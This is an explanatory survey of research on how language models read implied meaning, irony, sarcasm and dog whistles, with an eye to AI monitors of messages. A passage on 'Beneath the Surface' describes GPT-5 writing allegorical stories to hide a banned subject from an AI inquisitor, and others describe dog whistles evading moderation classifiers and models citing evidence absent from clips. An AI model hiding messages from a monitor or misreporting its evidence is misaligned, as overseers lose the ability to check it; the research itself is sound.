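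The evidence that Gemini outperforms people is weaker than it looks. Each phenomenon has 20 items, so each item is worth five points and Gemini's lead on English irony amounts to two items. The human scores come from ten native-speaking students per language, who were told to give their first, natural interpretation without overthinking. For humour, the correct answer is the punchline the scriptwriters used. In one item, Daniel tells a friend who has just been through a break-up to look on the bright side, and the answer marked correct is that Comic-Con is only nine months away. People chose the scripted line only two-thirds of the time. The scripts may also have been in a model's training data. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make the source harder to recognise, but they kept the wording of the dialogue.

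The drop from written items to dialogue could have a similar cause, since the PragMega questions had been public for years. Dialogue may also be harder for everybody. Cao and colleagues point out that native speakers still did much better on dialogue than most models, but they didn't test those speakers on the written items, so we don't know how far people's scores would have dropped.

Language made a large difference to some models. Across all tasks, the three Llama models scored 11 to 15 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Gemini lost less than one point and the four Chinese models scored slightly higher on average in Chinese. An overseer who chose a Llama model based on its English results would find it noticeably worse at interpreting Chinese.

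### One item, step by step

In one of the English dialogue items, Ben has a stiff neck, and Alex asks whether he has considered massage. Ben says yes, he relishes the thought of a stranger covering his body with oil and rubbing it. The model has to say what Ben meant, and it has four options:

- Ben finds the idea very unappealing (correct).
- Ben is keen to have a massage (literal).
- Ben thinks that massage is an underrated profession (associative, meaning that it only picks up the topic).
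- Ben would rather use a heating pad (a non-sequitur).

If Ben wanted a massage, he would probably mention his neck. Instead he leaves out the benefit and dwells on the stranger and the oil, off-putting details that Alex didn't ask for. If he chose them for a reason, he is most likely making fun of the idea that anyone would relish such a thing. That rules out the literal option, which is otherwise plausible because his reply starts with "yes", "relish" is a positive word, and nothing in the conversation contradicts him. The heating pad would fit with his dislike of massage, but he has said nothing to suggest it.

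A written item on irony makes this easier. A father is driving with two children who "are fighting all the time" in the back seat, and he remarks how pleasant it is here. The fact that conflicts with his words is in the story. Ben's words conflict with how people generally feel about being oiled by strangers, which the reader has to supply. This may be one reason most models did worse on the dialogue.

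### How often models take people literally

Because the wrong options carry labels, Cao and colleagues could count each model's mistakes by type. Literal errors made up 79% of the mistakes on written English items and 66% on Chinese ones. On dialogue the shares fell to 52% and 47%, but the models still had higher shares of literal errors than native speakers for all three phenomena in both languages.

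People made far fewer mistakes than the models, so the share of mistakes that were literal doesn't show how often each group took the speaker literally. Multiplying that share by the error rate gives literal errors as a proportion of all answers. On English irony, this is about 25% for the eight models together and 7% for people. On English maxims, it is about 31% and 13%. The gap is widest on Chinese irony, where models took the speaker literally in about 36% of answers and people in 3 of 200. The weaker models account for most of the models' literal errors. Gemini made only 24 mistakes of any kind in 180 answers on the English dialogue.

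The bias toward literal readings isn't universal either. On Chinese examples of flouted maxims, 36% of the models' mistakes were literal readings, close to the rate expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. More often, the models chose a non-literal meaning, but the wrong one.

Cao and colleagues suggest that literal options attract models because they overlap so much in meaning with the remark. A monitor that takes remarks literally can miss a veiled threat or wrongly flag a joke about murdering a colleague.

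### Telling the model to think about the speaker

The scores so far come from prompting the models directly for an answer. Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts that made the model write something first. With the step-by-step prompt, it wrote general reasoning about the text. With the theory-of-mind prompt, named after the ability to work out other people's mental states, it wrote what the speaker really thought, felt or intended. The researchers then gave the model the question again, along with what it had written. The table shows the results for items with labelled wrong answers, averaged over the eight models.

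| Items | Literal share of mistakes: direct | Step by step | Theory of mind | Accuracy: direct | Step by step | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, English | 79% | 80% | 73% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Written, Chinese | 66% | 67% | 60% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| Dialogue, English | 52% | 55% | 51% | 50% | 48% | 53% |
| Dialogue, Chinese | 47% | 51% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 54% |

Theory-of-mind prompts lowered the literal share in every row, while step-by-step prompts raised it slightly. On dialogue, the theory-of-mind prompts lowered the literal share by only one or two points, though accuracy rose by three to six points. Step-by-step prompts helped most on the yes-or-no replies, where accuracy rose by about 4.5 points.

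The most successful theory-of-mind wording asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". This is a strong cue to look for implied meaning, but it helps little if the model was already doing so. Gemini's overall English score fell from 93.5% to 91.8% with theory-of-mind prompts.

For these comparisons, Cao and colleagues switched off the reasoning that newer models do on their own, or set it to the minimum, so that it wouldn't interfere with their prompts. The scores may therefore understate what the same models could do with their normal reasoning.

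Telling a model what the speaker wants can also improve its replies. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages in which a user indirectly asked for information, asked for guidance or expressed a feeling. When the prompt described the kind of intent, people rated the models' replies as more relevant and better overall. The intent wasn't always obvious, though. When 51 people sorted the messages into the three kinds, the most popular label for a typical message got about 72% of the votes. GPT-4o's label matched the most popular one on 26 of the 30 messages.

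A related gap appears with questions that rest on false assumptions, such as asking how old the current king of France is, which assumes that France has a king. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how three models handled German political questions of this kind with how well they judged answers to them. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, seldom challenged the false assumption when answering. They were moderately good at judging whether an answer had accepted it, but the judging prompt told them what the false assumption was. A monitor tested only as this kind of judge could appear much better at spotting false assumptions than it would be on raw messages.

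### Remarks from real telephone calls

Sitcom writers want the audience to get the joke, so their lines may be easier to interpret than what people say to each other in private. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 implied meanings from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that they play golf near home. The researchers showed each model the remark and the implied belief, and asked whether the belief was true or false.

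People accepted the implied belief for 78% of the telephone remarks. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, accepted it for 60%, and the other leading models, including GPT-5.4, fell below 50%. On 144 invented two-line exchanges, the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, reached 81%, compared with 91% for people.

A score below 50% could reflect caution rather than a complete failure to understand. Every belief in this test was one that the remark implied, so a model that answered "true" only when the evidence was firm would have scored badly. For example, living near a golf course doesn't prove that anyone plays golf. The comparison with people is also loose, because people rated each belief from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a belief as accepted if its average rating was above the participants' own typical ratings.

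Conversely, a model can answer a test item correctly without understanding the remark. When the researchers removed the remark and the context, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still got every item of the "some, so not all" type right. Both models seem to favor "not all" regardless of what the speaker said.

Speakers can cancel an implicature, so Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models would revise their interpretation when this happened. The golfer, for instance, goes on to say that the house is taking up time. In the telephone conversations, Qwen3-32B with reasoning became less confident of the implied belief in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. But it both accepted the belief at first and then became less confident in only 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people. A monitor reading a long thread has to do both, because a speaker may hint at something worrying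 in one message and withdraw the hint in the next.

### Taking away the answer options

PILAPS gives the model a list of interpretations that always includes the correct one, whereas ordinary messages come with no such list. The list also cues the model, on every item, that the remark may not be meant literally.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, removed the list by using a party game. A speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 70, one speaker gave the clue "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The researchers collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues and had language models guess too.

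The largest models guessed the target almost as well as people did. With clues written by people, Qwen3-32B missed by 9.9 points on average, while people missed by 9.0. The average guesses of the best model in each family also had a correlation above 0.9 with people's. But a model's guesses tended to cluster around one or two numbers, while people's were more spread out. If a monitor does the same with an ambiguous message, it will be too confident in one reading.

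Models were worse at giving clues than at interpreting them. Qiu and colleagues improved their clues by making the model consider how a listener would respond. The model proposed 32 clues and then chose among them according to

P(clue | target) ∝ P_speaker(clue | target) × P_listener(target | clue).

The first factor is how likely the model was to offer the clue, and the second is how likely it thought a listener was to guess the right number from it. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3-32B's first clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84. When the model took the listener into account, its clue changed to "novella", and people guessed 49. A human speaker offered "Hollywood movie", and people guessed 59. Overall, human listeners missed by 15.5 points with the model's direct clues and by 11.6 with its best method, which was still worse than with human clues.

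The game has no answer options, but the listener does know which scale the clue is about. The reader of a message with a hidden subject has to work out what the subject is.

### Hinting to some readers and not others

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) studied meaning that only part of the audience should get. In a game based on *Dixit*, a player describes a picture card and scores if some of the other players identify it, but not all of them. Models tended to make their clues too obvious. For a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". About 75% of GPT-5's clues and 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's led all the other players to the card.

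The models became subtler when they knew their partner had read the same stories, and the stronger ones gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. When the researchers gave two models the same stories without telling them that they shared them, neither showed much sign of working it out.

The researchers also tested reading, with machine-written allegories of 27 historical events that never named the people or places involved. A model had to interpret each story as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. Only the historian's prompt said to look for historical connections, so it was the only one that cued the hidden meaning. These are the percentages of stories for which each model identified the event:

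| Model | Literary critic | Deep reader | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 45 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 26 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 21 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 9 | 49 |

The cue raised every score by at least 20 points. GPT-5-mini hardly ever identified the event without the cue, but with it did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller hints helped too. For example, giving the author a name typical of the country concerned raised GPT-5's score as a deep reader from 45% to 57%.

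The uncued scores may understate how perceptive the models were, because a critic who discusses a story's themes without mentioning history hasn't necessarily missed anything. The cued scores don't measure false alarms, because every story was an allegory. The test included no human comparison, and stronger models have appeared since.

In a last experiment, a model played an innocent author working under censorship. It wrote up to ten stories about a banned subject, with the goal that a sympathetic critic would recognise the subject and a state inquisitor would not. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers. The inquisitor had a file on the author, and the critic had the author's earlier stories. GPT-5 was the most successful author, getting an average of 2.2 stories past the inquisitor with the message intact. It never succeeded when the file described the author as an opponent of the state.

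A control author wrote only about the approved subject but still "succeeded" 0.4 times on average, because the critic found dissent that nobody had put there. GPT-5's successes always came after it had switched from stories to other kinds of text, such as neutral manuals, which the critic read as parody. It is hard to tell whether GPT-5 had hidden a message in them or the critic had imagined one.

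## Detecting irony and sarcasm

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 95% or more on the English irony questions in PILAPS, but those questions come with a list of interpretations. A monitor must first decide whether the writer was being ironic at all, a task researchers usually call sarcasm detection. Tests for it ask outright whether a text is sarcastic, so the scores measure how well a model detects sarcasm when told to look for it.

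### Which cues survive in writing

The best cue is often a clash between the words and the situation. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collected sarcastic tweets from the people who wrote them. One says that staring into the fridge without ever choosing anything "is a cool way to diet", and any reader can see that this isn't a real diet. Another thanks a book's author for being "so entertaining" at a signing. The tweet's writer explained that the book's author had berated them there for claiming to be flying to Singapore straight afterwards. The tweet doesn't mention this, so a stranger would probably think the thanks were sincere.

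Knowing about the speaker can also make it clear whether a remark is sarcastic. A third tweet calls an event a big conspiracy and adds that "they" have been faking the moon landings for years. The writer was mocking conspiracy theorists, but a believer could have posted the same words sincerely.

In speech, tone helps too. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that "Yeah, right" can be sincere agreement or a dismissal depending on context and intonation. Plain text has no intonation, so some writers add a marker such as the hashtag #sarcasm or, on Reddit, "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) suggest in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* that Reddit users may need markers more than most because they are largely anonymous and share little background. In a sample from July 2014, 0.9% of Reddit authors used one, compared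 with 0.002% of Twitter authors.

Wording is a weaker clue. A simple classifier that Khodak's team trained on Reddit comments learned to treat "obviously", "clearly" and "so fun" as signs of sarcasm, and "lol" and smiley faces as signs of sincerity. But people use all of these both sarcastically and sincerely.

### Who decides that a remark was sarcastic

Khodak's team built SARC, the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus, using Reddit users' habit of marking sarcasm with "/s". It contains 533 million comments, of which about 1.3 million carry the tag. The team kept only comments by authors who had already shown they knew the convention. It also dropped replies to sarcastic comments, because people often join in a joke without tagging their replies.

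The team then checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand. Only 1% of the tagged comments used "/s" to mean something else, but 2% of the untagged ones were clearly sarcastic. Because only 0.25% of all the comments have the tag, these rates imply about eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one. The 2% is based on ten comments, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from four to fifteen, but the tag clearly misses most sarcasm. People also tend to leave it off when they think the joke is obvious, so SARC over-represents sarcasm that people feared others would miss.

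Hashtags have similar problems. Somebody who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is talking about sarcasm, not using it. *SarcasmBench* (2024), a comparison of language models on six older datasets, describes removing 7,804 noisy tweets from a set of 51,189 collected by hashtag.

Other researchers ask readers to judge whether a text is sarcastic. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) describes one such dataset of 9,400 posts from online debates, half of them labelled sarcastic. Readers' judgements can differ widely from writers' hashtags. Oprea and Magdy recovered 1,832 tweets from a dataset whose makers had removed the sarcasm hashtags before showing the tweets to readers. Of the 831 tweets that originally had such a hashtag, readers judged 58% not to be sarcastic. Perhaps the writers had added the hashtag because the words alone didn't make the sarcasm clear.

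MUStARD and its larger successor, MUStARD++, provide a third source, short clips of television dialogue with transcripts. Half of the 1,202 clips in MUStARD++ are sarcastic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* that some of the labels depend on a facial expression or gesture. A monitor that reads only the transcript misses these cues.

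Oprea and Magdy built the iSarcasm dataset by asking Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each user submitted four tweets they had already posted, one sarcastic and three sincere. They also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist removed tweets with unclear or unjustified explanations. The dataset has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets, and none of them contains the usual sarcasm hashtags.

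### How often readers miss what the author meant

Oprea and Magdy knew from the people who wrote the tweets whether each one was meant sarcastically, so they could measure how well other readers recognized the intent. Three crowd workers judged each of 459 tweets, and the majority vote set the label.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
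| Author was sincere | 50 | 322 | 372 |

The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets and mistook 13% of the sincere ones for sarcasm. Sincere tweets made up 45% of those they called sarcastic, and their F1 was 61.6%. They also didn't agree much with one another (kappa between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair), even though Oprea and Magdy had chosen readers of the same gender and country to limit cultural differences.

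This limits any monitor that learns from readers' labels. One that copied these readers perfectly would still have an F1 of only 61.6% against the authors' intentions. F1 stays the same when precision and recall are swapped, so a monitor that correctly identified every author's intention would also score only 61.6% against the readers' labels. A very high score on reader-labelled data is therefore evidence that a model agrees with readers, but weaker evidence that it can identify what writers intend.

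A monitor could beat these readers' 61.6% if it had the rest of the thread, the author's earlier posts, or more background knowledge than three crowd workers. But some intentions can't be recovered from the text, however skilled the reader. The tweet alone, for example, doesn't show what happened at the book signing.

The detectors of the time did far worse than the readers. The best one reached an F1 of 36.4% on iSarcasm, with 79% recall but only 24% precision, though the same design had scored 87.4% on tweets labelled by hashtag. Newer models have long since overtaken these small neural networks, but the mismatch between kinds of label persisted. *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), an entry in a sarcasm detection contest, reports that adding other datasets to the iSarcasm training data made its model worse, probably because those datasets were collected and labelled differently.

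### Near-perfect scores on invented posts

Much newer models can look as though they have solved the problem. For ContentBench, Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 mostly cheap models in September 2025 on 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. The models sorted each post into one of five categories: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral question or description of a procedure. Half of the posts form a balanced set with 100 in each category. The other 500 are all sarcastic and form the "hard-sarcasm" set. These are some of the results, in per cent:

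| Model | Recall on hard sarcasm | Macro-F1 on balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 72.3 |

A model that labelled all praise sarcastic would score 100% on the hard set, which contains only sarcastic praise. The leading models weren't doing this, since they also recognised sincere praise in the balanced set. GPT-5 Nano scored only 4.6% and GPT-5 Mini 99%, though both ran with minimal reasoning. On the balanced set, the 59 models recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts on average, compared with at least 93% for every other category.

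The way Haman made the posts explains much of this. Haman instructed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write posts that a person would easily understand but a language model would misclassify. For the hard set, Haman kept only posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong and that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled sarcastic. Haman looked over the final labels but had no independent human readers.

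Posts that readers disagree about, like many in iSarcasm, would rarely pass this procedure. The sarcasm is nearly always of one type, lavish praise for weak evidence. One post uses the words "deeply impressed" about a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness before an exam raised marks by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised this as sarcasm, and the rest took it for genuine praise. But the post includes the weak result, so a model needs only a little statistics to detect the sarcasm. The prompt also describes this pattern, defining sarcastic critique as positive language with an ironic tone that expresses criticism.

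The high scores show that cheap models can apply this definition almost perfectly when the evidence is in the text. The low scores matter when a small model screens posts for a better one, because it could mistake mockery for praise and fail to flag it.

### Sarcasm that people wrote

The same model can do very well on Haman's posts and poorly on other material. Llama 3.1 70B had a macro-F1 of 97.6% on Haman's balanced set but scored only 63.6% when Li, Zhang and colleagues tested it on MUStARD++ transcripts. GPT-4o scored 67.5% on the same transcripts. The two tests differ in several ways, including the number of categories, but progress between model generations can't explain a 34-point gap for one model.

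Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RAM-SD*, compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained separately on each dataset. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Test | GPT-4o, untrained for the task | RoBERTa, trained on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Online debates, first version | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| Online debates, second version | 72.0 | 76.7 |
| MUStARD | 65.8 | 66.0 |
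| Tweets | 63.2 | 69.1 |
| Average | 67.8 | 70.4 |

RoBERTa probably did better than GPT-4o because it could learn from training what each dataset's annotators tended to call sarcastic, not because it understands sarcasm better. GPT-4o had no such training. Results from the system that Zhou's team built are consistent with this. The system shows GPT-4o three sarcastic and three sincere examples that resemble the post, each with an explanation, and then combines the analyses from several specialised prompts. Its average score was 77.7%. Removing the examples lowered its score on tweets from 87.1% to 80.9% but made no difference on MUStARD.

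Examples from the platform, labelled by people who know how its users talk, may help a monitor more than a general instruction to look out for sarcasm. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may need the examples less, but they will still have to match labels that the annotators might not have agreed on.

### The BIG-Bench tasks

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, includes a task called Snarks. The model sees two nearly identical sentences and picks the sarcastic one. The collection's successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), has a harder task called SARC Triples. The model reads three Reddit comments from SARC, along with the posts they reply to, and gets credit only if it correctly classifies all three as sarcastic or not.

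This scoring gives lower results than scoring each comment separately would. Random guessing scores 12.5%, and a model that was right about each comment 75% of the time would score about 42% if its mistakes were independent. In the original 2025 tests, models built for reasoning did worse on this task than GPT-4o, which answered directly. Scores on the benchmark as a whole have since risen. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page lists 74.4% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, against 44.8% for the best model in the original tests. That figure is an average over 23 tasks, from spatial puzzles to humour, so it could have risen without any gain on sarcasm.

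SARC isn't easy for people either. Khodak and colleagues gave five people 100 pairs of replies, each with the full conversation, and asked which reply in each pair was sarcastic. Individuals were right 82% of the time on average, and the majority vote was right 92% of the time. A classifier that used only word counts was right 73% of the time.

Choosing between two replies is also much easier than a monitor's job, because one of the two is always sarcastic. On comments about politics, the word-counting classifier picked the right reply in 76% of pairs. When it labeled every reply in a conversation, where about 23% were sarcastic on average, its F1 was 27%.

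### Adding voice and video

If plain text loses the tone, a model given audio and video of the speaker should do better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SarcasmReasoner*, tested this on MUStARD++ and on MCSD, a set of 2,705 clips from Chinese stand-up comedy. They compared untuned models that take text, audio and video with two small classifiers trained on clips from the same datasets. One classifier was a support vector machine, a decades-old method that finds the boundary that best separates two classes. The scores are again macro-F1.

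| System | MUStARD++ | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, trained | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Collaborative gating, trained | 67.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, untuned | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, untuned | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untuned | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, untuned | 50.1 | 58.0 |
| SarcasmReasoner (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after training) | 72.1 | 77.1 |

Every untuned model trailed both trained classifiers, which shows that hearing and seeing the speaker isn't enough by itself. The classifiers had the same advantage as RoBERTa, and the untuned models were open and modest in size, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do with a video.

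To train SarcasmReasoner, the team had the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight explanations for each clip, covering the words, the voice and the picture in turn. The smaller model learned from the explanations that led to the right answer. The team then rewarded it for correct answers and for citing evidence that a third model judged to be in the clip. The reward for evidence was necessary because such models may cite evidence that isn't in the clip, such as a mocking tone or rolling eyes, even when their answer is correct. A reviewer who trusted such an explanation would think the evidence for sarcasm was much stronger than it was.

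The final model beat the support vector machine by two points on MUStARD++, or about four of roughly 180 test clips. The reward for evidence helped the model catch more sarcasm on both datasets, but also made it label more sincere remarks as sarcastic.

Sound may add less than one would expect. In the earlier study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a classifier trained on the words of MUStARD++ reached an F1 of 69.1%, one trained on the voices reached 67.5%, and one trained on both reached 70.8%. The team also had GPT-4o and Llama 3 label transcripts of a comic podcast, and the two models disagreed on 2,884 of 11,024 utterances. Two phonetics students then listened to these utterances, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.58. One remark that ended up labelled sarcastic is one that many listeners would call playful. A host who was recording in the same room as a colleague for the first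 time said that they were usually "separated by oceans and stars".

### Readers from different places

Labels also depend on where the readers come from. Oprea and Magdy describe an experiment by Joshi and colleagues in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had judged. Indian and American readers disagreed with each other more than readers of the same nationality did. The Indian readers also disagreed among themselves more than the Americans did, which suggests that they were less sure how to take American tweets, despite their training in linguistics.

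A monitor trained on American judgments could misread irony and sarcasm from Indian, Nigerian or Scottish users. The common English datasets do little to prevent this. About 97% of iSarcasm's contributors were in Britain or the United States, and the podcast data reflects American habits.

Models trained to detect sarcasm in one language can do much worse in another. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained their model only on English sitcom clips, it scored 69.1% on English but 59.7% on Chinese. Training only on Chinese comedy gave 69.8% on Chinese and 63.7% on English. Some of the loss must come from moving between sitcoms and stand-up rather than between languages. Varieties of English are closer to one another than English is to Chinese, but a monitor's mistakes across them can be harder to notice because it recognizes every word.

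### Jokes taken for threats, and threats for jokes

Suppose an office worker writes, "If the printer jams again, I'm burning this place down." A monitor that interprets this literally reports a joke as a threat, but one that too readily classifies remarks as jokes may dismiss the same sentence from someone who has been buying petrol.

Suppose a monitor flags every violent-sounding message it doesn't think is a joke, and misjudges these messages as often as the iSarcasm readers misjudged tweets. Given 9,900 jokes and 100 serious threats, it would flag about 2,960 of the jokes and dismiss 13 of the threats. Only about 3% of its flags would be right. Violent jokes may be easier or harder to recognise than ordinary sarcastic tweets, so the real numbers could be quite different. But when jokes greatly outnumber threats, a monitor that takes even a small share of the jokes literally will overwhelm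 the overseer with false alarms.

Making the monitor better at catching sarcasm reduces false alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss more threats. SarcasmReasoner's training had this kind of side effect, making the model more likely to read sincere remarks as sarcastic. The change would look like pure improvement on a benchmark that reports only recall on sarcastic posts. Anyone choosing a monitor for threats should also check how often it labels sincere statements as sarcastic, using statements that sound violent rather than praise for academic papers.

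Writers' own accounts of whether they were being sarcastic are less useful to a monitor than they were to Oprea and Magdy. Their volunteers had nothing to gain by lying about old tweets, whereas someone questioned about a threat has a strong reason to say it was a joke. If a monitor let through messages tagged "/s" for sarcasm, people who wanted to threaten someone would soon learn to add the tag.

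A sarcastic message can still be harmful. "Lovely house, it would be such a shame if it burned down" is sarcastic about the shame but may be serious about the fire. A monitor that correctly labelled the message sarcastic and stopped there could miss a threat.

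## Recognising dog whistles that are already known

Sarcasm often leaves a clue in the text, such as lavish praise for something plainly bad, but dog whistles may leave none because their users don't want outsiders to notice anything unusual. "Soy", for example, normally refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock a man as liberal, weak and effeminate. A monitor must have learned this second meaning, and it must then identify which meaning a sentence uses and respond suitably. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model that has learned the insult may wrongly detect it in a tofu recipe, and a model that interprets the insult correctly may still respond with similar insults.

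### What GPT-3 knew

Much of the research relies on a glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled. It lists 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with more than 1,000 spellings and variants. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the kind of person who signals with it, an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example. The team found the terms in academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis, so somebody had already publicly identified each one.

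The team tested GPT-3 on 480 forms of these terms, with 12 prompts for each, and one of the researchers checked all 5,760 answers by hand. These are the shares of answers that gave the covert meaning, with and without the two cues in the prompts:

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition of a dog whistle | 43.7% | 54.3% |

When the prompt didn't include a definition, adding one word to it more than tripled the score. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of 80.3% of the terms in at least one answer, so it had evidently learned many meanings that it often left out. The 8.5% score understates what it had learned, because someone who asks what "cosmopolitan" means without context usually wants to hear "worldly". But an overseer who got a dozen different answers about an unfamiliar term wouldn't know which one to believe.

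GPT-3 was much better with politicians' language than with internet slang. It gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal terms and 29.4% of answers about informal ones. When asked to produce dog whistles, it came up with 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the informal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised articles and posts that identify particular expressions as dog whistles. If so, models will be better at recognising codes that journalists have already explained than codes that outsiders still miss.

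### Newer models and example posts

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested seven newer open-weight models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Doctoral researchers who study these groups labelled 3,050 words from each forum. For each word, they asked themselves whether seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that the writer belonged to the group. This is close to the question in Henderson and McCready's model of dog whistles, where a listener updates a belief about the speaker's persona.

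The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, picked out the in-group words with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its users build new words from a few familiar parts, as in "looksmaxx" (to improve one's looks). Without 570 such words, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%. A reader who has never seen "looksmaxx" can at least tell that it is slang, but may take "soy" for the ordinary word.

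The team then had Llama-3.3-70B define words that the experts had confirmed, and experts graded 300 definitions in each setting. When the prompt contained only the word and a general description of in-group language, 44.7% of the definitions for Incels were correct. This rose to 90.3% when the prompt contained full instructions and ten posts that used the word. A monitor may therefore not need to have learned a term in training if it can look up how people on a platform use it.

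Ten example posts helped less with Stormfront, where 73.5% of the definitions were correct. Its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and context may show roughly what these are for but not what they stand for. "KLASP", for example, stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". Examples can also mislead the model. The forum word "apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts given to the model were about actual helicopters.

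When models were asked to identify in-group language, example posts raised recall but lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues think this may be because the prompt identified the source of the posts. A model told that posts come from an extremist forum may start to label ordinary words as in-group language.

Including definitions in the prompt can help too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a small Llama model classify short reports of antisemitic incidents. In one example, GPT-4o recognised the incident as antisemitic only after the prompt defined specific types of harm. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while labelled examples helped more with acts such as assault. These reports describe what somebody else said or did, so they are easier to interpret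 than a coded post with no commentary.

### Replacing a group's name with a code

Before platforms used general-purpose language models for moderation, many used toxicity scorers such as Google's Perspective API. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether dog whistles would evade it. They filled in 237 hateful sentence templates with the target group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Across the 7,665 resulting sentences, Perspective gave those with dog whistles the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

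Lower scores don't necessarily mean that Perspective misread the sentences. If someone writes "I hate bankers" and nothing else, most readers will take it as a complaint about bankers, so it is reasonable to score it lower than "I hate Jews". The test shows that writers can avoid detection by switching to a code, but it doesn't show that a better reader could have recovered the hidden meaning from those sentences alone.

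The results for slurs are more revealing because slurs have no innocent meaning. On average, sentences with slurs scored lower than the same sentences with the group's ordinary name, and the difference was largest for antisemitic slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective didn't recognise some slurs as references to a group.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found a similar reliance on group names when they tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Their four datasets covered explicit and implicit hate, but not dog whistles in particular. The table shows the results for a balanced sample of hateful and harmless posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

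| Service | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 55% | 22% |

Google Natural Language missed the fewest hateful posts but flagged half of the harmless ones. In another test, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, though only 200 were hateful. A service like this would give many false alarms when people discuss a group by name and could still miss an attack that replaces the name with a code.

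Some of the misses came from the choice of threshold. At the threshold Hartmann and colleagues used, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences from *ToxiGen*. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful sentences but also flagged more harmless ones.

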